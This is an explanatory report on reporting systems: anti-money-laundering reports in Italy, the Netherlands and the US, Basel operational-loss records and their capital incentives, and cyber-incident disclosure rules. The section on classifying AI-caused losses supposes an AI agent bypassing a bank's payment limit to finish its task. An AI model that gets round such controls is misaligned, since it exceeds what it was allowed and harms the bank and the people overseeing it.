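Italy provides a better test. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which the authorities inspected 325. It compares each inspected bank's reports before and after the inspection with those of similar uninspected banks. Inspections led banks to file about 18% more reports.

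The extra reports were no worse than the earlier ones. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates the risk of each from 0 to 5. Inspected banks filed about 1.7 more high-risk reports and about 1.6 more low-risk ones per quarter, and the high-risk share did not change significantly. The increase came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, from a reprimand letter to a fine. Other inspections had no clear effect. There were too few cases to compare letters with fines, so a letter may have been enough.

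Banks also rate the risk of their own reports. After an inspection, the share that banks marked as high-risk rose by about 7 percentage points, but the share that the authority rated as high-risk did not rise significantly. Gara and colleagues acknowledge that the banks may have been trying harder to find risky transactions, or may have wanted to look as if they were. The four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, the two bodies that carried out the inspections. The authorities also did not choose banks at random, so the comparison depends on how well the statistical matching worked.

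Even so, the study is good evidence that pressure can lead banks to file useful reports, not just junk. This is consistent with Takáts, who also expects penalties to help up to a point. The median Italian bank in the sample filed only two reports a quarter, so many banks may well have been missing real cases that an inspection could prompt them to report. A US bank that already reports its weakest suspicions would have far fewer real cases to add.

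*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) is more pessimistic about Italian reporting from 2009 to 2012. Italy had just moved from fixed reporting criteria to a "risk-based" system, in which banks use their own judgement. Dismissed reports rose from 7% of the number received in 2008 to 18% in 2009, which suggests that banks had begun to report on weaker evidence. The figure then fell to 9% in 2010 and 2.5% in 2011.

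The later improvement is hard to interpret because the authority was falling behind. The share of reports it had not analysed rose from 8% in 2008 to 37% in 2011, and it could not dismiss a report before analysing it. A new computer system then helped to clear the backlog, and in 2012 the unanalysed share was back at 8% and dismissals were at 5%. Better processing thus seems to have solved much of a problem that Takáts would have addressed with lower fines or a fee.

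Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also conclude that banks missed fewer real cases after the reform. That would be an important benefit of the extra reports, but they had no count of missed cases and inferred the decline from their theoretical model. Their regression results raise further doubts, because the table shows recorded laundering rising with the standard of evidence that banks required, while in the text they describe it as falling.

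### The Dutch exception and how it ended

Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, compared the United States with the Netherlands, which had also given banks more discretion over what to report. Suspicious activity reports from US banks and similar institutions rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. Dutch reports, excluding money transfers, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. The Dutch financial intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be truly suspicious, and money laundering convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

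Dutch banks risked little by staying silent. The maximum fine was €150,000, and prosecutors set fines of between €175 and €11,250 in three quarters of the cases that reached them. Unger and van Waarden attribute the contrast with the US to the two countries' legal cultures. US businesses expected harsh penalties and lawsuits, while Dutch officials preferred advice and had worked out the new reporting criteria with the banks and other industries. If they are right, the US could not get Dutch results simply by reducing one fine.

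The comparison makes the Netherlands look somewhat better than it should. Money transfers made up 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007, and the total including them rose that year. The Dutch government had also raised the threshold at which banks had to report certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have cut the number of reports even if banks had not become more selective. And the Dutch unit could link the reports to police, tax and social security records, so its better data may have contributed as much to the convictions as the banks' restraint did.

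The low reporting did not last either. DNB, the Dutch central bank, later noted that its legal powers had expanded and that banks' reports of unusual transactions had risen sharply. Dutch ministers eventually complained that an "overreaction" by banks and supervisors was hurting honest customers, according to Vixio, a regulatory news service. They proposed a more risk-based approach, which the earlier reform had also promised.

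### Silence despite the fines

Large fines and millions of reports have not ended under-reporting in the United States. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, among other charges, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated system left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts.

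TD Bank failed mostly at the first filter, detection. A compliance officer can't report a transaction that the system never flags, however large the fine for not reporting it. The case also shows why the number of SARs is a poor measure of compliance. An industry can file too many reports about the transactions it monitors while one of its largest banks leaves most of its own transactions unmonitored.

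It would therefore make sense to punish banks severely for not monitoring and mildly for misjudging a single transaction. Officially, US regulators already punish banks for poor procedures rather than for individual missed reports. But Takáts points out that in practice they judge those procedures by whether the bank reported the transactions that look suspicious in hindsight. A bank that expects this has good reason to report anything doubtful.

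### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Recent US reforms are meant to reduce that fear. In October 2025 FinCEN (2025) and the federal banking regulators issued guidance that the industry had long requested, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025). Under the guidance, a deposit just under $10,000 does not require a SAR unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding a CTR. After filing a SAR, banks also don't have to review the customer again to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. In 2000 FinCEN had suggested reporting repeated activity at least every 90 days, which could produce a series of SARs about the same behaviour.

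The guidance also confirmed that banks need not document a decision not to file, although earlier guidance had encouraged them to. Banks will save a lot of work on alerts that turn out to be harmless, and will no longer feel obliged to defend each decision in writing to an examiner. But these records are one of the few places where an auditor could look for suspicious transactions that a bank noticed and wrongly dismissed. Without them, it will be harder to tell whether a fall in SARs means fewer useless reports or more missed crimes.

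In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader rule that would let banks move resources from low-risk customers to higher-risk ones. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) reports that Treasury officials complained that the current system too often measures success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports. The proposal would reserve significant enforcement for systemic or significant failures to carry out a compliance programme. But Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal would not make regulators more lenient towards banks that fail to set up a proper programme.

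This comes close to separating the two penalties. A bank with a working programme would have less to fear from one wrong decision, but a bank that didn't monitor most of its transactions would still face severe punishment. Whether banks would then file fewer weak reports depends on examiners, because a compliance officer who still expects criticism for every missed case will keep filing them.

The proposal did not change the dollar thresholds. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the $10,000 limit for CTRs. Gacki replied that Treasury leaders were discussing the thresholds for both kinds of report "at the highest levels" (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold for collecting identifying information on cross-border transfers, according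 to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

Banks have a strong case for a higher CTR threshold. Adjusted for inflation, $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that a threshold at that level would have eliminated at least 90% of CTRs every year since 2014. Investigators can reply that the reports they open are valuable, since the main subject of nearly 67% of the IRS's criminal investigations was associated with a CTR. GAO found that agencies opened only 5.4% of the reports, but a small share of 167 million reports can still help with a large share of a few thousand cases.

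The right threshold depends on how many of the reports that investigators use concern amounts between $10,000 and $72,880, and neither percentage measures this. If most of them do, the higher threshold would save banks a great deal of work but deprive investigators of much of what they rely on. GAO recommended that, before changing the rules, FinCEN analyse which CTRs investigators were less likely to open. In June 2025 FinCEN said it was still working on this.

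## What do banks' records of their own losses show about thresholds and categories?

Suspicious activity reports concern customers' possible crimes. Banks must also record the money they lose through their own failures, such as a mistyped payment or a trader's hidden bets. These records are useful for studying how a threshold affects a set of reports, and what happens when recording a loss costs a company money.

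Regulators want the records because a bank needs enough capital to survive such losses. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and can absorb losses. The Basel Committee sets standards for bank regulators around the world, who then write their own rules. Its *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* counts fines and legal settlements as operational losses, but not the effects of a bad strategy or a damaged reputation.

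### What banks must record

The Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, in effect since January 2023, requires ten years of loss data from banks above a certain size. A supervisor can ask a bank to sort its losses into seven event types:

| Event type | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader deliberately misstates the value of a position |
| External fraud | A hacker damages the bank's systems |
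| Employment practices and workplace safety | An employee wins a discrimination claim |
| Clients, products and business practices | Staff sell customers unsuitable investments |
| Damage to physical assets | A flood destroys a branch |
| Business disruption and system failures | A software fault stops payments |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk enters the wrong amount |

The Committee developed these categories with the industry's help, according to *Operational Risk Management*, and they resemble insurers' categories of hazards. They have lasted a long time, and the entry for internal fraud in the Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003) is almost the same as today's. Old and new losses are therefore easy to compare, but the categories are older than most of the technology banks now use.

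The collection threshold is €20,000, which national regulators may raise to €100,000 for larger banks when calculating average losses. It applies to the net loss, after recoveries such as insurance payments, which the bank can subtract only once it has received the money. Subtracting recoveries is reasonable for measuring capital, but it hides some serious mistakes. If an employee sends €10 million to the wrong account and the recipient later returns all of it, the net loss is zero and the event is left out of the calculation.

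Losses with a common root cause count as one event. If thieves steal customer data and the bank reimburses hundreds of customers for the resulting fraud, it must add the reimbursements together. Without this rule, a bank could stay below the threshold by treating each reimbursement as a separate small loss. Losses from the same event are also added together across years, so €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next make a single recordable loss of €23,000.

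Banks must have someone independent review whether their loss data are complete and accurate, and auditors must regularly review the procedures for collecting the data. A bank may ask its supervisor for permission to remove a loss that is no longer relevant, for example because the bank has sold the business that incurred it. The Committee expects this to be rare, and the bank must publish the number and total value of the losses it removes.

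### What a threshold removes

Small losses are much more common than large ones. Analysts often describe large losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of recorded losses bigger than some amount x is

(t / x)^α

where t is the threshold and α, the tail index, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger. With an index of 1, losses above €1 million are a tenth as common as losses above €100,000. Raising the threshold from €20,000 to €100,000 then leaves 20,000/100,000, or 20%, of the recorded losses and removes the other 80%.

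It removes much less of the money. The table below assumes an index of 1 and a largest possible loss of €100 million.

| Size of loss | Share of records | Share of money lost |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 to €100,000 | 80% | 19% |
| €100,000 to €1 million | 18% | 27% |
| €1 million to €10 million | 1.8% | 27% |
| €10 million to €100 million | 0.2% | 27% |

The higher threshold leaves out 19% of the money lost, which may be acceptable for calculating capital because it cuts paperwork by 80%. It is much more harmful when the purpose is to learn from failures, because a €30,000 payment error can have the same cause as a €30 million one and happens far more often. The higher threshold would also make the bank look worse, raising its average recorded loss from about €170,000 to about €690,000 with no change in how often or how badly it fails.

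Analysts can correct for a threshold if they know what it is. This is harder with losses that come to light through newspapers and court cases, because no fixed amount makes a loss newsworthy. De Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2006), in *Capital and Risk*, studied commercial databases of such losses and found that larger losses were more likely to be included. Incident reports are similarly skewed towards severe events.

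To correct for this, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues treated the size at which a loss becomes public as an unknown that varies from one event to the next, and estimated its distribution together with that of the losses themselves. They had to assume a mathematical shape for the true losses, because they inferred the missing losses from the gap between that shape and the database. If the assumed shape is wrong, the correction will be wrong too. Public databases of AI incidents that rely on press reports probably have the same bias, and it is less clear what shape to assume for them.

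### Why competitors share their losses

Banks also have a private source of data on each other's failures through ORX, an association of financial firms. ORX collects loss records from its members in a common format, removes the names and gives members access to the pooled data.

Members join because the losses that could ruin them are too rare for one bank to study alone. Under the Pareto distribution above, a bank with 1,000 recorded losses would expect only two of more than €10 million. Fifty such banks would have about 100 between them, which is enough to see what kinds of failure cause large losses and roughly how large they get. Contributing reveals little that would help a competitor, who gains no obvious advantage from learning that an unnamed bank lost €2 million to a software fault.

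Anonymity works less well for the largest losses, which other banks may recognise from the news. A member could also use the pool's data while leaving out its own most embarrassing failures. But it has less reason to leave them out than a bank reporting to a regulator, since reporting a loss to the pool doesn't by itself raise the bank's capital requirement or bring a fine.

### How recording a loss can cost a bank money

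Under the Basel standard, a bank's recorded losses can affect how much capital it must hold. The calculation starts from the business indicator, a measure of the bank's volume of business taken from its accounts. The business indicator component (BIC) is 12% of the first €1 billion of that indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above. The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. The internal loss multiplier (ILM) compares the two:

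ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

Required capital = BIC × ILM

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. When LC equals BIC, the multiplier is exactly 1. A bank with higher losses for its size must hold more capital, and one with lower losses can hold less. For a bank with a BIC of €1,000 million, which corresponds to a business indicator of about €6.9 billion, the results are:

| Average recorded losses per year | LC | Multiplier | Required capital |
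|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | 0.541 | €541m |
| €20m | €300m | 0.742 | €742m |
| €40m | €600m | 0.868 | €868m |
| €66.7m | €1,000m | 1 | €1,000m |
| €100m | €1,500m | 1.132 | €1,132m |

If the bank improves its controls and cuts its losses from €40 million to €20 million a year, it eventually needs €126 million less capital. It gets the same reduction if it keeps losing €40 million a year but records only half of it. If shareholders' money costs the bank five percentage points a year more than borrowed money, leaving out those losses saves it about €6 million a year.

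The standard requires a bank that fails its data standards to hold at least the full BIC, €1,000 million in this example, and to disclose this publicly. Compared with honest recording, omitting losses lowers the bank's capital requirement by €126 million if nobody notices and raises it by €132 million if somebody does. Omission therefore lowers the expected capital requirement unless the chance of discovery is about 49% or more. The real deterrent is probably stronger, because supervisors can apply a multiplier above 1 and may punish the bank in other ways.

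A bank would have to falsify its accounts to hide a large loss entirely, so it is easier to record the loss in a different category. For example, when a borrower gets a loan with forged payslips and doesn't repay it, the loss stays out of the operational data if the bank has accounted for it under credit risk. After a system failure, repair costs count as an operational loss but upgrade costs do not. An honest employee could find either boundary hard to apply, and a bank with an incentive to keep its reported operational losses low would tend to decide doubtful cases in its own favour.

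### How late do banks recognise their losses?

A bank can also delay recognising a loss. Suppose the bank with average losses of €40 million pays €50 million to settle a lawsuit. Its ten-year average rises by €5 million and its required capital by about €27 million. The loss stays in the calculation for ten years from the date the bank enters it in its accounts, so entering it two years later postpones the extra capital by two years without shortening the ten-year period.

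For lawsuits, the relevant date is the day the bank sets money aside for the probable loss, and the bank has some discretion over when to treat a loss as probable. The Basel Committee acknowledges that in some countries the effect of a legal case may be clear before a bank sets up this reserve, and that practice varies between banks.

Banks in the ORX pool of loss records took more than a year on average to discover losses and recognise them in their accounts, according to *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020). Internal fraud and improper business practices took longer to discover than other events. Recorded losses rose sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, largely because large banks only then recognised losses from misconduct they had committed before it.

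This does not show that banks were delaying on purpose, since fraudsters hide what they do and lawsuits take years. But anyone using the records to judge the banks' conduct at the time would have seen the problem years too late. Banks therefore have to record when an event occurred, when they discovered it and when it entered their accounts. A supervisor can use these dates to separate slow detection from slow accounting, and has good reason to question a bank that regularly takes three years to recognise the kind of loss its competitors recognise in one.

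### Many regulators have dropped the multiplier

The Basel standard lets national regulators set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, in which case recorded losses do not affect capital requirements. According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, Australia, the EU and the UK have left loss history out of the calculation, while Canada, Switzerland and India have included it. Canada uses a threshold of 30,000 Canadian dollars.

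Regulators have not generally justified the choice as a way to get more honest records. Forvis Mazars' *Operational Risk* interprets the UK decision as an attempt to smooth the effect of the new rules on banks' capital. *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* reports that Travis Hill of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, doubted that anyone understood operational risk well enough to predict it. His doubt is reasonable, because a bank that has paid for one scandal may be less likely to repeat it, yet for ten years the formula treats the payment as a sign of further losses.

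The main objection to dropping the multiplier is that doing so also removes the reward for having fewer failures. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, welcomed lower requirements for firms with low losses and warned that a fixed multiplier would turn the requirement into a tax that rises with a firm's size. Dropping the multiplier would weaken the incentive to prevent losses, but most of it would remain. A bank that prevents a €50 million loss still keeps the €50 million, while the extra capital for such a loss, in the example above, costs it about €14 million over ten years. The incentive to leave the loss out of the records, by contrast, comes largely from the multiplier.

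US regulators have considered two other designs. Their 2023 proposal included the multiplier but did not let it fall below 1, according to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). The bank in the example would have had to hold €1,000 million whether it recorded annual losses of €40 million or €20 million, so it would have gained nothing by omitting any. Only banks with unusually high losses would have had a reason to hide them, and regulators need those banks' records most.

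In March 2026 the regulators withdrew that proposal and published a new one without the multiplier. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) explained to the Federal Reserve's board, in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, that the requirement would instead depend on a bank's income and expenses. It would apply mainly to the largest US banks, which have until now used their own models. *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, in National Mortgage News, reports that Hill remained sceptical even of this version and asked for comments on a simpler approach. Gayed (2026) reported in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* that the Federal Reserve had scheduled a vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026.

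The US proposal would also scale back some of the 2023 version's requirements for loss data. The EU has kept more of them. According to the European Banking Authority, EU banks with a business indicator above €750 million must still maintain a ten-year loss data set, even though their losses don't affect the capital calculation. The EU's approach seems better for an authority that wants to learn from failures, because banks keep the records but have less reason to falsify them. They still have some reason to, since the Basel standard requires larger banks to publish their annual losses whether or not their regulator uses the multiplier.

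### How would a bank record a loss caused by AI?

None of the seven event types is specific to AI, and a single faulty model could cause losses in several of them. Suppose many departments of a bank use the same model, which sometimes produces wrong figures. If a wrong figure leads the bank to overpay a supplier, the loss probably belongs under execution, delivery and process management, whose examples include "Model / system misoperation". If the model understates the risk of an investment to a customer, the loss belongs under clients, products and business practices, which includes "Model errors". If it miscalculates an employee's redundancy pay and the employee sues, the loss falls under employment practices.

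Under the rule on common causes, the bank should group these losses into one event. But it can do so only after somebody has traced all three to the same model. Until then, they will look like unrelated mistakes by three departments, and any that cost less than €20,000 may not be in the data.

Agents are harder to classify. Internal fraud includes acts intended to get around company policy, if they involve at least one "internal party". The Committee presumably had employees in mind. If an agent bypasses a payment limit to finish its task, an employee who doesn't think software can commit fraud would probably record the breach as "Model / system misoperation" again. That would put a breach that looks deliberate in the same category as an ordinary malfunction, though the two need very different remedies.

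A flag would solve part of this problem. The Basel Committee suggests one for losses related to climate change, which can also fall under several event types because a storm may damage a building, cut off the power or lead to a lawsuit. A bank could keep its existing categories and flag every loss that involved AI, along with the name and version of the model. The flag could still miss a loss if the employee who fills in the form doesn't know that a supplier's software contains an AI model.

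A flag would not help with failures that cost the bank nothing. If an AI billing system overcharges 40,000 customers by €40 each and the bank refunds them within the same accounting period, the errors total €1.6 million but the bank has no operational loss to record. If the bank never notices the error, the customers bear the loss and the bank again records nothing. Outsourcing creates a similar gap, because the bank counts only the losses it pays for itself. When the supplier of an AI system covers the damage, the failure stays out of the bank's loss data, even if the bank's own staff noticed it first.

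## What do data breach and cyberattack rules show about deadlines and publicity?

Banks can take more than a year to record an operational loss, and usually only their supervisors see the details. A company that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it within hours, and some laws also require it to tell the public. Quick notice gives people whose data was stolen a chance to protect themselves. But a company knows least about an attack in the first hours, and disclosing it publicly can lead to lawsuits.

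### The main duties compared

The first US law requiring companies to notify people of a data breach took effect in California in 2003. All US states had such laws by about 2022, according to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a paper on their effects. The EU has a general data protection law, the GDPR, and two newer cybersecurity laws. NIS2 covers important sectors such as energy and health, and DORA covers finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has its own rule for listed companies. CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure, will require reports to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

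| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Organisations holding residents' data | Exposure of certain personal data | Varies; 30 days in California since January 2026 | People affected, often also a state official | Partly; some states publish the notices |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations that control personal data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority; people affected if the risk is high | No |
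| SEC, Item 1.05 | Listed companies | Cyber incident material to investors | Four business days after deciding that it is material | Investors | Yes |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors | Actual or possible severe disruption, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | National cybersecurity authority | Not usually |
| DORA | Financial firms | IT incident that passes set thresholds | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness; two fuller reports later | Financial supervisor; clients whose money is at stake | No |
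| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | About 316,000 organisations, as proposed | Substantial cyber incident, or ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours after payment | CISA | No |

CIRCIA has been law since March 2022 but binds nobody until CISA issues the detailed rules. Congress set the 72-hour deadline in the law but left CISA the harder work of defining who must report what. CISA published a draft in April 2024, then missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a later target of May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US*). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, lists the scope, the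 deadlines and the overlap with other rules among the points that companies may still want to contest.

These laws apply to different kinds of failure. If thieves copy a retailer's customer records, state breach laws and the GDPR apply even though every service keeps running. If a faulty update stops a bank's payments for two days, DORA can apply without any attacker or leaked data. The theft of a company's secret designs may involve neither personal data nor an outage. In the US, a listed company's duty to report that theft would depend mainly on whether it matters to investors, and a privately owned company might not have to tell anyone.

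### A deadline depends on what starts the clock

The SEC's four-business-day deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To decide, the company must estimate lost sales, repair costs and legal claims, which can take weeks. A company that takes three weeks can therefore file almost four weeks after the attack and still be on time. The SEC does not allow unreasonable delay in making the decision, but outsiders rarely know enough to say when a delay became unreasonable.

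Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A $50 million loss is likely to be material to a firm that earns $100 million a year but may not be to one that earns $20 billion. Because the test measures harm to shareholders, the larger firm's breach may not be material even if it exposed the data of far more people.

Under the other laws, the deadline starts running earlier. Under the GDPR it runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, and under CIRCIA from when it reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. Under DORA, a bank must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the incident turns out to be major only later, the bank has four hours from then. A bank could still delay its report by classifying slowly, but DORA's thresholds are mostly numerical, so a supervisor can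 check afterwards when they were met. It is much easier to establish when an outage had affected more than 100,000 clients than when a loss became important to investors.

Some companies responded to the SEC's rule by using Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the section for material incidents, to announce attacks that they had not found to be material. In May 2024 the SEC's staff discouraged this and pointed companies to Item 8.01, a section for voluntary disclosures, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) reports that, of the 41 companies that disclosed a new incident after April 2024, 26 used the voluntary section and 15 the mandatory one.

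Most of these companies thus disclosed an attack without first deciding that they had to. Some may have wanted to inform investors early, while others may have been reporting defensively, to avoid a later accusation of silence. The count can't show how many companies decided that an attack was immaterial and filed nothing.

### One attack, reported in stages

Suppose a payments company is listed in New York and has an Irish subsidiary that is subject to DORA and the GDPR. In this invented case, an attack on the subsidiary leads to the following reports:

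| When | What the company knows | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | Payments have stopped; staff suspect a software fault | None yet |
| Monday, 14:00 | The outage has hit over 100,000 clients and cost over €100,000; the subsidiary classifies it as major | First DORA notice, due by 18:00 |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Investigators find that an intruder caused the outage and copied customers' data | GDPR notice, due by Friday, 10:00 |
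| Thursday | The type of attack and a better count of clients | Second DORA report, due 72 hours after the first |
| Sunday | Payments work again | Update to the second DORA report |
| Monday, two weeks after the attack | The parent company decides that the attack is material | SEC filing, due by Friday |
| A month after the Sunday update | The root cause and the full cost | Final DORA report |

The first notice gives the wrong cause, but this does little harm because the supervisor still learns on Monday evening that payments have failed and can ask whether other firms have the same problem. The second report corrects the cause, and the final one explains how the intruder got in. A single deadline would produce either a fast report that might stay wrong or an accurate one that arrived too late to warn anyone.

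Financial firms use one template for all three DORA reports, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws. They fill in the fields due at each stage and may include information for later stages early. The supervisor can see the whole incident in one place, and the firm doesn't have to describe it from scratch each time.

Investors, by contrast, might hear nothing official until the 19th day. Companies can amend an SEC filing as they learn more, but Greenberg Traurig found that the amendments often do not make clear when the company discovered the new information. Without that date, a reader can't tell whether the company was slow to investigate or slow to disclose what it had found.

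The three sets of rules also require reports to three recipients in the weeks when the security team is busiest. In the US, CIRCIA could add to the reporting load, because the draft rule covers 72,000 defence contractors that already report incidents to the Defense Department. The law sets up a council to reconcile overlapping federal reporting requirements, and many of the comments on the draft asked for closer alignment, as Mascellino reports.

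### How DORA adds up small incidents

A bank could have many small failures with one cause and never reach a reporting threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) partly prevents this by counting recurring incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. An incident that affects critical services is generally major if it passes two thresholds, such as affecting more than 10% of a service's clients or more than 100,000 clients, lasting more than 24 hours, or costing more than €100,000. Some malicious break-ins are major even if they don't pass two thresholds.

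Suppose the same software fault stops a large bank's payments three times in five months. Each outage lasts an hour, affects a different 40,000 clients and costs €40,000. None would be reportable alone, but together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, which passes two reporting thresholds.

The Basel rule adds up related losses across years, but DORA's window is six months, so a fault that recurs every seven months would never count as recurring. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, recommend similar grouping for AI incidents, whose individual harms can be small but very numerous.

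DORA's rule can only connect incidents within one firm. An authority that receives reports from many firms can look for the same attacker across them, if the firms describe incidents in comparable terms. In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form that uses the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. According to Mascellino, the agency expects the form to reveal trends across incidents that would otherwise look separate.

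### What the Hive count can and cannot show

The FBI counted the victims of the ransomware group Hive from inside the group's systems, so the count included victims that wanted to keep the attacks secret. Authorities can't rely on getting such a count every year. FBI Director Christopher Wray told reporters he was not sure the bureau had ever had such access on quite this scale, according to The Record.

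Wray's estimate that about 20% of Hive's victims had reported is rough. He gave it at a press conference. Hive also attacked companies abroad, and it is unclear whether those that called only their local police counted as having reported. The figure also does not show whether the victims that reported had suffered more damage than the rest.

The 20% figure can't be applied to cyberattacks in general. Ransomware attackers demand money, so practically every Hive victim knew about the attack. Companies can miss a quiet theft of data, so the police probably hear about a smaller share of those thefts. Many of Hive's known victims were schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and a former agent told Axios that critical infrastructure had become much better at calling the FBI. If so, victims in other industries may have reported even less often.

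The 20% also doesn't measure how many companies break a reporting law. Most victims had no general duty to call the police, and some may have notified a regulator or their customers instead. Many expected the police to get in the way. In a 2021 survey cited by Axios, about 45% of cybersecurity professionals thought that involving law enforcement would slow down recovery and distract their IT teams. During the Hive operation, the FBI gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims while they were under attack. Help of this kind gives companies a better reason to call than a reminder of civic duty does. In an earlier case, in 2021, however, the FBI had reportedly held on to a key for nearly three weeks.

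### The attacks that companies hid from investors

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines whether companies withheld attacks when they were supposed to disclose material ones. It covers 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015, drawn from two databases. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company knew of the attack but said nothing for at least two days, and outsiders then found out, for example because customers noticed stolen card details or the hackers boasted. In the other 86, the company treated the attack as immaterial, in some cases by not responding to reports of it.

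They then compared what happened to the companies' shares:

| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall over three days | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| Average fall over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones, whereas severe events are usually more likely to get through each stage on the way to an authority. A manager whose pay and reputation depend on the share price has the most to gain from hiding the worst attack, while a nurse has little to gain from hiding a patient's fall.

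The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though. Outsiders are more likely to discover a large theft than a small one, so the 47 discovered cases may be more severe than the attacks that stayed hidden. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, not just the attack. Amir and colleagues used other measures of severity, such as the number of stolen records, and again found that the withheld attacks were worse. Those measures don't depend on how investors reacted, but they still cover only the attacks that were discovered.

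They also estimated how suspicious investors must be before a manager discloses an attack. If the company says nothing, investors value its shares slightly lower because it may be hiding an attack. This discount is P × D, where P is the probability that the company is hiding an attack and D is the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager who wants a high share price discloses an attack only if disclosure would lower the price by less than this discount.

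For D they used the 3.56% monthly fall after discovery. They assumed that the falls after disclosure are spread evenly between zero and the largest fall a manager would accept. The average of 0.72% is then half of the maximum, which gives:

P = (2 × 0.72) / 3.56 ≈ 0.40

Assuming an even spread, the figures imply that managers disclose when investors already think there is a 40% chance of a hidden attack. Without that assumption, they support only a minimum of about 20%. The 40% is not the share of attacks that companies hide, which can't be calculated from the data because attacks that nobody discovered are missing.

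*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of the study, reports that companies most often justify their silence by calling the attack immaterial. The three researchers think the real reason is probably fear of litigation, since lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. Lawsuits also follow when outsiders discover an attack, but a company that stays silent has a good chance of avoiding discovery.

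A vague disclosure rule can also tempt managers to profit from their silence. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were more likely to trade their company's shares before disclosing an attack when disclosure depended on their own judgement than when state law clearly required it.

These attacks happened long before the SEC introduced its four-day rule in 2023. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) examines filings under the new rule and measures share prices from the trading day before each filing to five trading days after it. But a sample of filings excludes attacks that companies didn't disclose, so the study can't show whether the rule reduced concealment.

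### Do breach notices protect the people affected?

Breach laws could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive a notice can cancel a card or watch their credit record, and companies may spend more on security to avoid having to send notices. States adopted their laws in different years, so in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could use complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission to compare identity theft over time in states with and without a law. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported that an earlier version of the study, with data from 2002 to 2007, had found a reduction of only about 2%.

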